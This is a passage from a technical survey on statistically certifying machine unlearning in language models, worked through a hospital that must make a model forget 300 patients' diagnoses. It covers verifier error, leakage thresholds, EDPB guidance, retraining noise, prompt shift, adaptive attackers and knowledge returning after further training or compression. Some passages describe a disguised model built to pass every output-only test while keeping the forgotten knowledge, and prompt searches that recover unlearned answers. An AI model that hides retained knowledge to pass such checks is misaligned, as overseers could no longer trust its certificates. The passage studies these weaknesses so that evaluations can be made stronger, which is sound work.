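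When leaks are rare, the basic version improves on human labels alone only if the verifier disagrees with people less often than answers leak. The hospital's verifier disagrees on about 2% of answers and the leakage rate is about 0.9%, so the team would do better to use the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, gives the verdicts less weight when they are less useful. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods were more likely than their own test to approve a safe model, but they argue that their test has the advantage of showing which kind of error the verifier makes.

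Rare leaks also make t hard to estimate. At a leakage rate of 0.9%, finding 50 leaks would mean labelling more than 5,500 random answers. A team might instead collect leaks from the original model, before unlearning. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is then biased, because the labelled set contains too many leaks, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the verifier's error rates are the same for the labelled answers as for the answers being evaluated. In unlearning, these rates may differ, because the original model states a diagnosis openly and a verifier will catch its leaks more easily than an unlearned model's hints. The estimate of t would then be too high and the corrected leakage rate too low.

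### When a verifier saves human labels

If 1% of answers leak, a verifier that never flags anything is right 99% of the time but useless for finding leaks. A formula by Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that, at this leakage rate, a verifier equally accurate on leaks and clean answers must be right more than 99% of the time on both to beat human labels alone. The requirement is much looser when about half the answers fail. Even so, none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

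*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Using the judge would have saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The largest saving was about 31%, when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B. These figures leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to label.

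Choi and colleagues also describe a way to use unreliable scores without correcting them. They sort answers into groups by score, have people label a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are badly calibrated. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received proportionally more labels, and 4.6 points when all groups received the same number. A hospital could group answers by the verifier's score this way.

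Most tests of these methods involve failure rates far above 1%. A main example in *Noisy but Valid* uses a limit of 25%, and the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) use judges that are right only 60% to 80% of the time. It is less certain how well the intervals work when leaks are very rare.

### Adding classifier error to a certificate for images

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) bounds how often an image generator still draws a forgotten concept, such as violence or a celebrity's face, and includes the verifier's error in that bound. The method slightly shifts the numerical form of a prompt about the concept. One classifier checks whether the shifted prompt still expresses the concept. If it does, the generator makes an image, and a second classifier checks whether the concept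 appears in it.

The bound adds the rate at which shifted prompts lose the concept, the rate at which the second classifier detects the concept in images, both classifiers' measured error rates, and four margins for sampling error. Adding the errors, unlike multiplying them, doesn't require assuming they are independent. However, the measured error rates must hold for the kinds of prompts and images used in the test.

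The paper's example is an SDXL-Turbo generator that has not undergone unlearning. The shifted prompts lost the concept of violence 26.8% of the time, and the classifier detected violence in 15.8% of images, for a total of 42.6%. The classifiers' error rates of 13.4% and 13.7%, plus 4 percentage points for sampling margins, add another 31.1 points. The result is 99% confidence that the generator draws violence at most 73.7% of the time. With these error rates and margins, the bound could not fall below 31.1% even for a generator that never drew violence.

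The sampling margins are small because the method uses 138,156 text trials, but in the main experiments these are variations on 600 prompts per concept. Mansi and colleagues argue that Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials, not different prompts. That is correct for a claim about variations on those 600 prompts, but the sample size for a claim about new prompts is 600.

Some of the published bounds are also lower than the theorem seems to allow. For one unlearning method applied to ten artistic styles in the SD-Turbo generator, the average bound is 5.1%. Sampling margins account for 4 points of this, leaving 1.1 for everything else. But the paper reports accuracies of 94.2% and 93.1% for that generator's classifiers, so their errors should add nearly 13 points. Unless the classifiers were far more accurate on those ten styles, the published figure leaves out part of the classifier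 error.

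## Where the threshold comes from and how much data can test it

Every test so far has taken α, the highest permitted leakage rate, as given. Statistics can show that a system leaks in at most 1% of its answers, but not that 1% is the right limit. A developer can base the limit on the harm that leaks cause, or on how a model trained without the data behaves.

### Absolute and relative limits

A team sets an absolute limit by deciding how much harm it can accept. Suppose the hospital can accept an average of one leaked diagnosis a year. Staff ask 5,000 questions a day about former patients, or about 1.8 million a year, so α is 1 in 1.8 million. To show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit, the team would need about 5.5 million clean answers, or three years' worth of questions. At this confidence level, any small limit α requires about 3/α clean answers.

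A limit that reflects the harm may therefore be impossible to test before deployment. A limit of 1% is convenient because 299 answers are enough to test it, but that doesn't make it safe for patients. The choice of an absolute limit also depends on how much people use the system. If staff ask twice as many questions, the hospital has to halve α to keep the expected number of leaks the same.

A relative limit allows the system to leak only slightly more than a retrained model would. It requires no estimate of harm, but it requires a model that never saw the data. Where retraining isn't feasible, Yoon and colleagues would accept the strongest reasonable substitute if the developer states what it is. The hospital might be able to retrain if it had started from a ready-made language model, because it would only have to repeat its own part of the training.

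A relative limit also requires more test data, because the team has to estimate two leakage rates. Suppose both models have a true leakage rate of 2% and the hospital allows the unlearned model to leak up to one percentage point more than the retrained one. For an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence, the team needs roughly 2,400 answers from each model. With a fixed limit of 3%, it would need only about 1,600 answers from the unlearned model.

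A fixed limit and a relative limit give different results when the retrained model can predict the forgotten answers from other data. For example, *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model retrained without 1% of its data was 75.2% accurate on the forgotten examples and 75.3% accurate on new test examples. The original model was 100% accurate on the forgotten examples. The retrained model would fail a fixed limit close to zero but pass a relative limit.

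A model can also meet an absolute limit but fail a relative one. Suppose a patient has a rare disease that a model retrained without the patient's records would name in 1 of 10,000 answers, and the unlearned model names it in 50 of 10,000. The unlearned model meets an absolute limit of 1%, although it names the disease fifty times as often as the retrained model. It would also meet a relative limit with a margin of one percentage point, so for rare leaks the margin has to be a ratio.

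### What data protection authorities ask

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities of the European Union. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. For every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data from the model itself must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The section on anonymity contains no numerical limit for either likelihood.

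Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. The EDPB also warns that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. It says a model can't be anonymous if it is designed to supply personal data from its training when asked about a specific person. So if the hospital's model still answers questions about current patients, it can't be anonymous, however thoroughly it has forgotten the other 300.

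The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft from July 2026, confirm that the likelihood of identification doesn't have to be zero, only insignificant. They explain "insignificant" by reasons identification might fail, such as impossibility, disproportionate effort or an effective legal prohibition, rather than by a percentage. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant for everyone in it, and an attack that works on even one person counts as a success.

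A leakage rate averaged over 300 patients can't meet a standard of this kind. If the hospital chose a 1% limit for each patient and wanted 95% confidence that all 300 limits hold, the Bonferroni correction would require 866 clean answers about each patient, or about 260,000 in total.

The draft also contains a relative test for cases where someone can infer a fact about a person from supposedly anonymous data, such as an AI model, but no one can trace how. The EDPB suggests producing the data again without that person's records. The inference relies on the records if it works only with them, but if it works just as well without them, it comes from knowledge about the population at large and doesn't count against anonymity. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure for an elderly patient would pass if it made the same prediction when trained without the patient's letters. This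 comparison needs a separate retrained model for each patient.

None of this sets a standard for deletion requests. The anonymisation guidelines expressly offer no guidance on laws that require the erasure of the original data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) is another draft open for comments until 30 October 2026. In it, the EDPB suggests that, for sensitive data such as health information, unlearning may become an alternative to output filters or retraining if algorithms can "guarantee deletion of specific data". The draft doesn't define such a guarantee, so the hospital still has to choose and defend its own α.

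### An experiment with invented facts

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested fixed and relative thresholds on models small enough to retrain many times. They used nine open language models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on ordinary Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to retain. To get the retrained model, they repeated this training without the four forget facts.

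Without the retained facts, the task would be trivial, because a developer could unlearn perfectly by restoring the model from before training on any invented facts.

Five random seeds for each of the nine models gave 45 model-and-seed cells. In each cell, Yang and Yeung applied four or five unlearning methods in four versions each, producing 820 candidates. Two of the methods were gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. The other three are meant to move the model back towards its earlier state. One trains it to match the earlier model's probabilities on the forget facts, one subtracts the parameter changes caused by learning those facts, and one switches off selected weights.

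The study scores a model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true answer, measured in nats. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30 nats. Each additional nat divides the probability by e, about 2.72, so a model that retains a fact has a low score on it.

Researchers often judge unlearning by how closely a candidate matches the retrained model on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung tested candidates that looked adequate by this measure on new phrasings of the same facts. The candidates had lost the familiar wordings but still retained much of the knowledge. Their scores on the forget facts averaged 2.82 nats (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16) below the level for facts the model had never learned, which is a factor of about 17 in probability.

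A relative threshold can therefore fail even with a perfect reference model, if the tester compares the two models on the wrong questions.

### Fixed thresholds that the retrained model failed

Yang and Yeung first required a candidate to pass three tests. One screens for signs that the forget facts remain in the candidate. A second requires a score of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%.

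The third is a round trip, in which the tester teaches the candidate the forget facts again and measures how far its output probabilities then differ from the original model's on retained facts and ordinary text. If unlearning did no other damage, relearning should restore something close to the original model. The difference must not exceed 0.5 nats.

Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed all three tests. The retrained model did hardly any better, so the low pass rate does not necessarily mean that the unlearning methods are poor. The table shows how many of the 45 cells the retrained model and the original model each passed in. The original model's result on the screen comes from a separate set of phrasings, on which the retrained model passed in 44 cells.

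| Test | Retrained model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for the forget facts | 43 | 0 |
| Retained facts, at most 0.5 nats | 11 | 4 |
| Round trip, at most 0.5 nats | 7 | 14 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

The original model should fail the screen because it knows the forget facts. But it also failed the second test in 41 cells, even though it had learned the retained facts and should have passed easily. It failed because small models don't learn invented facts that well from so little training. Its median score on the retained facts was 1.20 nats, a probability of about 30%.

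The round trip had a similar fault. When Yang and Yeung taught the original model the facts it already knew, its probabilities shifted by a median of 0.92 nats. Most of the shift came from the extra training and grew with the number of steps. With 15 steps, the shift was below 0.5 nats in three of the five model families, but in the OLMo-2 family it was at least 1.4 nats for every number of steps they tried.

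A developer can avoid this mistake by running the utility tests on the original model before setting any limits, which requires no retraining. If the hospital's original model already fails on 8% of retained questions, an unlearned version is unlikely to meet a γ of 5%, and its failure would not be evidence that unlearning harmed the model.

### Retraining noise

A relative threshold needs a margin, because no candidate can match a retrained model more closely than retrained models match each other. To estimate this margin, Yang and Yeung retrained three times in one cell of each family, compared the scores on each fact, and took the 90th percentile of the differences.

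The result ranged from 0.82 nats in the most consistent family to 2.92 in the Qwen family, with a median of 0.93. A difference of 0.93 nats means that one retrained model assigns an answer about 2.5 times the probability that another does. In the Qwen family, the factor is about 19.

The Qwen margin is wider than the average gap of 2.82 nats that revealed retained knowledge in the candidates. A threshold that allows for this much noise may pass models that retain a similar amount of knowledge. The estimates are also rough because three retrainings allow only three comparisons between models. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that more retrainings would give a better tolerance.

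### How many facts the screen needs

The screen compares the forget facts with control facts, which are invented facts of the same type that no model has learned. For each fact, the tester measures the difference between the candidate's score and that of the base model, which never learned any of the facts. If the candidate retains the forget facts, their scores will have fallen relative to those of the controls. The tester ranks all the differences and checks whether the forget facts are concentrated at the low end.

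Suppose there are m forget facts and n control facts. If the candidate has really forgotten, the forget facts are equally likely to occupy any m of the m + n ranks. There are C(m + n, m) such arrangements, and the most suspicious one puts all the forget facts at the bottom. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

1 / C(m + n, m).

With K candidates, the tester has to correct for multiple tests. The study uses Holm's method, in which the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/K before the tester can reject anything. The screen can exclude a candidate only if

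C(m + n, m) ≥ K / 0.05.

Most cells had 20 candidates, which put the p-value cutoff at 0.25%, so the screen needed at least 400 arrangements. Four forget facts and four controls give only 70. Even if a candidate retained all four facts perfectly, its p-value would be 1/70, or 1.4%. With this design, the screen excluded none of the 820 candidates. With sixteen controls, there are 4,845 arrangements, and the screen excluded 498 candidates.

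It is easier to add control facts than forget facts, because each new control only requires asking the finished models another question. Adding forget facts would change what the model has to learn and unlearn. With four forget facts and 20 candidates, at least eight controls are needed.

Meeting the condition makes exclusion possible but not likely. Four forget facts and sixteen controls form 64 pairs. To exclude a candidate at the strictest cutoff for 20 candidates, the forget fact must have the lower value in at least 60 of those pairs. Suppose a candidate clearly remembers three facts and has truly forgotten the fourth. The fourth is then equally likely to have any rank among the controls, so the screen would exclude the candidate only 29% of the time.

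The choice of null hypothesis matters more than the formula. In Learn then Test, the null hypothesis is that a setting leaks too much, so a team with too little data cannot certify any setting. The screen's null hypothesis is that the candidate has forgotten, so with too little data every candidate passes. Correcting for multiple tests makes candidates even harder to exclude. With four forget facts and sixteen controls, the screen could not exclude any candidate if a developer submitted 243 of them.

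### Not shown to retain, and shown to be equivalent

The 322 candidates that survived the screen have not been shown to retain the forget facts, but a tester needs an equivalence test to claim that they match a model that never learned those facts. The tester chooses a tolerance and shows equivalence only if the data reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is above the tolerance and the hypothesis that it is below minus the tolerance.

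Suppose the hospital's unlearned model leaks in 6 of 200 answers and a retrained model leaks in 4 of 200. A 90% confidence interval for the difference, which corresponds to testing each side at 5%, runs from about −1.6 to +3.6 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the team hasn't shown that the models differ. It also extends beyond one point in both directions, so 200 answers from each model are too few to show that they are equivalent within one point.

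Among the 322 survivors, the forget facts and the controls differed by a median of 1.93 nats, about twice the typical retraining noise. With a tolerance of 0.93 nats, 28.0% of the survivors passed the equivalence test. The other 72% did not necessarily retain the knowledge. Some may have made the forgotten answers less probable than the controls, and with four forget facts the test will also fail some candidates that are equivalent.

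Anyone who claims successful forgetting should carry the burden of proof, so the equivalence test is the right one for a certificate. The screen is still useful for discarding bad candidates early because it needs no retrained model.

### Recalibrated thresholds and abstention

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with relative ones. A candidate must still pass the screen, and its median change on the forget facts must match the retrained model's to within the family's retraining noise. They compare its results on the retained facts and the round trip with the original model's, using the same tolerance and a small noise correction that makes the test stricter.

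Under these rules, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. In the other 30 cells the procedure abstained, certifying no candidate. The method that switches off weights did best, with 16 of 100 candidates certified. The method that matches the earlier model's probabilities had none certified because its candidates retained the facts in new phrasings, although it was among the closest to the retrained model on the trained phrasings.

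The choice of tolerance strongly affects these numbers. Of the 38 certified candidates, 29 came from the Qwen family, which has the noisiest retraining. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest family tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every cell, only 4 candidates in 4 cells passed. Noisy retraining makes a certificate easier to get, which is a concern for a safety test because a developer could widen the tolerance by retraining less consistently.

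Across the 15 cells, the selected candidates averaged 0.80 nats from the retrained model on new phrasings of the forget facts, while the candidates that looked best on trained phrasings averaged 5.17 nats. Yang and Yeung note that the 0.80 figure is low partly because the procedure selects for it. The 5.17 figure is more informative, since nothing forced the usual measure to do so badly.

The relative thresholds require the retrained model in the same cell, and a developer who has that model can deploy it instead of an unlearned one. These thresholds are more useful in research, for finding out on small models which methods and tests are reliable.

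The certificate also assumes that nobody designed the candidate to pass. In one challenge, Yang and Yeung left the original model's knowledge intact and lowered the scores of the tokens in the forget answers by a fixed amount. This disguised model passed every test based only on a model's outputs in 12 of 45 cells. They argue that no finite set of questions can rule out all such disguises.

Abstention may mean that the candidates are bad, that the test had too few facts, or that the controls were unsuitable, so it doesn't prove that every candidate retains the data. A hospital that gets no certificate needs to know the reason, because more test questions help only if the test had too few facts. It also needs a fallback, such as retraining or taking the model out of service.

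### Why TOFU is the boundary case

The screen assumes that a model that never saw the forget facts would treat them like the controls. The assumption holds for arbitrary invented facts but fails on TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. Yang and Yeung used Phi-1.5 with the version of TOFU that removes 20 of the 200 authors, along with the benchmark's own retrained model.

The retrained model scored between about 0.5 and 2 nats on the forget questions and the controls scored about 8, at least a 400-fold difference in probability. TOFU's answers share a style, so a model trained on the other 180 authors can predict much of an answer about an author it was not trained on. This predictability also helped the retrained model produce correct answers to most forget questions in the repeated-sampling experiment.

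No reasonable amount of unlearning can make the forget answers as surprising as the controls. The screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three seeds, so the procedure correctly abstained. With 40 forget questions and 40 controls, lack of data wasn't the reason. The size of the gap suggests that the controls also differed in style. Closer imitations of TOFU's questions might therefore narrow it, but they wouldn't help with facts that the retained text implies.

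Yang and Yeung generalise this in a theorem about choosing a candidate without a retrained model. Under their assumptions, a reliable rule exists only if the developer can infer the retrained model's level of forgetting from what can be observed without that model. For example, two hospitals could obtain identical results when testing their candidate models, although a patient's diagnosis appears only in the deleted records at the first hospital. At the second, letters about the patient's wife also mention it, so a retrained model would still learn it. The right level of forgetting differs, but any rule based on the test results makes the same choice for both hospitals. Yang and Yeung assume that no candidate is adequate in both cases, so the rule must be wrong in one.

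A developer can estimate whether a fact is inferable from the retained data by giving the base model the retained evidence in the prompt and comparing its score on the fact with the original model's. If the evidence makes the answer easy, the fact is inferable and the controls are a poor guide. In 25 test cells, the estimate ranked cases in nearly the same order as real retraining did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But it was off by 1.7 nats on average, more than the typical retraining noise, so a developer can use it to identify an unsuitable threshold but not to set a new one.

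## Prompts, attackers and later changes that the calibration data did not cover

A bound on the leakage rate applies only to one population of prompts and one version of the system. The hospital's team drew its 2,000 questions from the kinds that staff ask. If people ask other kinds of questions, or the hospital changes the model, the test no longer supports the 1% claim.

### What a list of forget questions represents

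Suppose all 2,000 questions were short, direct and in English. People can reach the same diagnosis by rewording the question, asking it in Spanish, or mentioning the patient after twenty messages about something else. They can also ask which clinic the patient attended and what that clinic treats, two questions whose answers reveal the diagnosis only when combined. To catch that kind of leak, the team has to judge whole conversations.

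Successful unlearning on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of success on others. Yang and Yeung found models that could no longer recall a fact when prompted with the trained wordings but could still recall it when prompted with new ones. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others and can reinforce harmful content in them.

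The simplest remedy is to list the kinds of prompt and test each one separately. With five kinds, a 1% limit on each and 95% confidence in all five limits together, the Bonferroni correction requires 459 clean answers per kind, or 2,295 in total. The overall limit of 1% then holds however often people use each of the five kinds, but it doesn't cover kinds missing from the list.

### How the choice of forget data changes the results

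The developer also has to choose the data for unlearning. Jha and colleagues studied this choice for requests that a model stop reproducing particular songs and books. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books, and each request covers 50 works. It counts a 100-character passage as extractable if a model, given the preceding 100 characters, has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the passage exactly.

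Text from a well-known work appears in many places. In one training corpus, exact five-word matches from at least 147 documents covered 94% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The researchers also found the lyrics in program code and in a food review. Part of a recent song matched older text because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

Jha and colleagues searched training corpora for text that matched the requested works, then used it as forget data for SimNPO, a simplified version of negative preference optimization. Averaged over six models, this removed only 20% to 22% of the extractable passages from the requested works, and 23% to 26% of those from works nobody had asked to remove. When they used the test passages themselves as forget data, the figures rose to 99% and 86%, and scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

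The unlearning method mattered just as much. Three methods were tested on three models with the same forget data from one of the searches. On average, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the requested passages, the activation method of Li and colleagues removed 32.8%, and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own token probabilities, removed 98.2%. But UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the extractable passages from other works.

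The 99% figure can't support a guarantee, because the researchers unlearned the same passages that they tested. They did this to check the benchmark, not to propose a practical method. Even a fresh sample of exact passages would leave out paraphrases and translations, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The damage to other works also matters when choosing retained questions. If the hospital tests γ only on questions about visiting hours, it may miss that the model has forgotten current patients whose records resemble the deleted ones.

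### The cost of untested prompts

Suppose the leakage rate is at most 1% on the tested kinds of prompt, but 5% of use is of an untested kind. In the worst case every untested prompt leaks, so the overall limit is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%.

Nearly all of this comes from the untested prompts, so a larger sample of the tested kinds would hardly lower it. A small test of the missing kind would help much more. If 72 answers to such prompts are all clean, the team can be 97.5% confident that the leakage rate for these prompts is at most 5%. The hospital's original test supports its 1% limit at the same confidence. Both limits then hold together with 95% confidence, which puts the overall rate at no more than 0.95% + 0.25% = 1.2%.

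The team also has to know the 5% figure. It can estimate this share from usage logs, but only after launch, and the share may grow.

### Weighting the calibration prompts

Sometimes the kinds of prompt stay the same and only their frequencies change. Suppose 90% of the calibration questions were in English and 10% in Spanish, but after the hospital opens a new clinic, half of all questions are in Spanish. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of prompts changes but the system still answers any given prompt as before.

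Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting each calibration example by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability in use divided by its probability in calibration. An English question gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a Spanish one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. They then set the threshold as in split conformal prediction, but count each score in proportion to its weight. They also add the new prompt's weight at the worst possible score, because they don't know that prompt's score yet.

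The marginal guarantee then holds again under three conditions. The team must know the ratio or estimate it well from many new prompts, which don't need labelled answers. The system must not have changed, and every kind of prompt in use must have had a chance of appearing in the calibration set. If that set had no Spanish questions, weighting could not correct for their absence. Weighting by language alone also assumes that the clinic's Spanish questions resemble those in the calibration set.

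Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a 90% coverage target. After they shifted the test data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases, while the weighted version covered 90.8%. They knew the exact weights in this comparison because they had created the shift themselves.

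Weighting made coverage vary more from run to run because a few heavily weighted examples had a large influence. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 720 for the hospital's 2,000 questions (1,800 in English and 200 in Spanish).

A high-probability guarantee can require more calibration data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares several ways to get one, including a weighted version of Learn then Test and rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the team keeps each calibration prompt with a probability equal to its weight divided by the highest weight. The hospital would keep all 200 Spanish questions and about one in nine of the English ones. The 400 or so questions it keeps in total are a proper sample of the new population, so the exact bound applies to them. But 400 answers support a 1% limit only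 if none of them leaks. If the model still leaks at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of seeing no leaks in 400 answers is about one in five.

Rare kinds of prompt make this worse. In an example from the same paper, one kind has a likelihood ratio of about 21, as it would if its share rose from 0.05% of prompts in calibration to about 1% in use. If a bound scales with the highest ratio, the effective calibration set is then 21 times smaller, so the hospital's 2,000 questions would count as only 95. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), which extends risk control to shifted data, also warns that large ratios may require larger calibration samples and that errors in an estimated ratio add to the error in the bound.

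### Bounds based on how far the population has moved

If the team can't work out the likelihood ratio, it may still be able to put an upper bound on how much the population has changed. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) shows that the average of a loss between 0 and 1 can't differ between two populations by more than this distance. If the distance is at most 5%, a 1% limit therefore becomes 6%. The limit for the mixture with 5% untested prompts is slightly lower, at 5.95%, because the team knows that the other 95% still come from the old population.

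Farinhas and colleagues also cover thresholds that the team sets by conformal risk control. The team gives each calibration prompt a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, normally before seeing the data, with higher weights for prompts more like the new one. For a 0/1 loss, their theorem states that

expected loss ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is how much the distribution of the whole sequence of examples changes, in total variation distance, when calibration prompt i and the new prompt trade places. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. If prompts are independent and each calibration prompt's distribution is within 5% of the new one's in total variation distance, dᵢ is at most 10%, so the extra term is less than 10 percentage points.

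Low weights on distant prompts shrink the extra term, but they also reduce the effective size of the calibration set. In one experiment on simulated data that changed over time, Farinhas and colleagues multiplied the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. The total weight then stays below 99, so the lowest limit α that the method could support is slightly above 1%. The hospital could not set a 1% limit with those weights, however many questions it used.

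An earlier bound in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) needs no weights, but it adds up the distances instead of averaging them. If 2,000 calibration prompts each come from a distribution within 0.1% of the new prompt's, this bound adds 200 percentage points, which makes it useless. The bound of Farinhas and colleagues adds at most 0.2 points in the same case.

The team cannot work out the distance from any of this. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually unknown, although the team may have good reason to think that recent prompts are closer than old ones. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) takes a related approach and bounds the risk for every population within a stated neighbourhood of the tested one. For example, if the team assumes that no prompt is more than twice as common in use as in the test, the leakage rate can at most double,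 so the hospital's upper bound rises from 0.72% to 1.44%. The team has to assume the size of the neighbourhood too.

| Correction | What the team must know in advance | Result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | every kind of prompt people will use | 1% for any mix of five kinds, with 2,295 clean answers |
| Worst case for untested prompts | the highest share of untested prompts | 5.95% if the share is 5% |
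| Weighting | the likelihood ratio for each prompt | 2,000 questions count as 400 to 720 |
| Limit on the likelihood ratio | the highest ratio | 1.44% if the ratio is at most 2 |
| Limit on the distance, for a fixed system | the total variation distance | 6% if the distance is 5% |

### Attackers who choose their prompts

These corrections assume that the team knows something about prompts before they arrive. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next prompt, so the attacker's prompts are not exchangeable with the calibration set. Alkhatib and colleagues require this exchangeability for their guarantee.

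Suppose the hospital's model leaks on 0.4% of staff questions, always the same ones. An attacker who finds one of these questions can repeat it and share it, and every later attempt will succeed. The 1% limit on staff questions still holds, but it doesn't limit how often this attacker succeeds. Weighting doesn't help, because the team would have to know which rare prompts the attacker will find.

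The team can still make a statistical claim about a particular attack. It fixes an attack program and a maximum number of queries, runs the program against randomly chosen patients, and counts the attack as successful if any answer in a run leaks. If 299 independent runs produce no leak, the team can be 95% confident that the program succeeds in at most 1% of runs. A better program, or the same one with more queries, needs another test.

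### Why no list of questions can certify every prompt

Asking a system questions can't establish that no prompt will make it leak. Suppose a tester asks a fixed list of questions, gets only answers that leak nothing, and certifies the system. Another system could give the same answers to those questions but reveal a diagnosis when asked one that isn't on the list. The tester would see identical results, so any rule that uses only those results and certifies the first system must also certify the second.

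Choosing the questions at random prevents a developer from preparing for a known list, but the test can bound only the share of prompts that leak. If one prompt in a million leaks, a test of 2,000 random questions will miss it 99.8% of the time. The tester also cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

Yang and Yeung built disguised models that passed every output-only test in 12 of 45 cells. But they limit the impossibility argument to tests that use only a model's outputs and allow any model as a candidate. A tester who can inspect the weights, or who knows how the developer produced the model, may be able to prove more.

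### Knowledge that returns

Further training can also change a model's answers, even when the training material is harmless. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a model that answered 29.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly after unlearning. After a very small amount of further training on retained data, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%.

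Such a fast recovery suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, but further training can also teach a model something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model older than the TOFU benchmark, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy also rose on held-out questions about people it could not have known, evidently because the questions share patterns that help a model guess. A tester can account for this by giving a retrained model the same further training as the unlearned one. Only the difference between the two models is evidence that knowledge survived unlearning.

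Prompts can add information too. In one test, researchers used an automatic search to find text that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% when added to each question. Feng, Xu and colleagues estimate that the added text could hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to record that many correct answers. The text therefore had room for the answers, but the search had used fewer than ten questions, so it could hardly have copied the answers to more than a thousand others. In a further experiment, Feng, Xu and colleagues raised the accuracy of a model that had not undergone unlearning from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they take as evidence that the text supplied knowledge. It may instead have helped the model use what it already knew.

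Feng, Xu and colleagues' results on answer formats are more convincing. With text of this kind added to the questions, accuracy was 53.9% when they checked which of the four letters had the highest probability, and 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote. Similarly, further training largely restored accuracy when they compared letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially for models unlearned with negative preference optimization. The same model can therefore seem to have recovered the knowledge in one format and not in another. The researchers recommend that evaluators report leakage in several formats and state how much information their tests add.

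*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compares twelve unlearning methods and also finds that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success. A model's resistance to further training on related material differs substantially from its resistance to training on unrelated tasks, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

### Updates, released weights and successive requests

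A guarantee covers one combination of weights, system prompt, tools, filters and decoding settings. If the hospital gives the model access to a new database, rewrites its system prompt or replaces the filter, it has a new system with an unknown leakage rate. Developers often save money by compressing a model, which means storing its parameters less precisely. Yang and Yeung cite research in which this frequently restored information the model had seemed to forget. If the hospital runs a compressed model, it should test that version.

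When a developer releases a model's weights, other people decide which filters to use and what further training to do. The developer can test a few likely modifications, but each result covers only the modification tested. A proof that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from one retrained without the forgotten data is more useful here because it still holds after such changes.

Each new round of deletion requests also produces a new system. If 20 more patients ask for deletion, the hospital needs to test the resulting model on all 320, since the new training may have changed its answers about the first 300. The team should also set a separate limit for the latest group. If questions are spread evenly across patients, only 6.25% concern the new ones, so a model could leak on 16% of those questions and no others, and still meet an overall limit of 1%.

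### Error budgets and repeated looks at the data

A team that tests every new version will eventually certify a bad one by chance. If 100 versions all have leakage rates just above the limit and the team tests each at the 5% level, it should expect to certify about five of them. Versions with leakage rates far above the limit will rarely pass.

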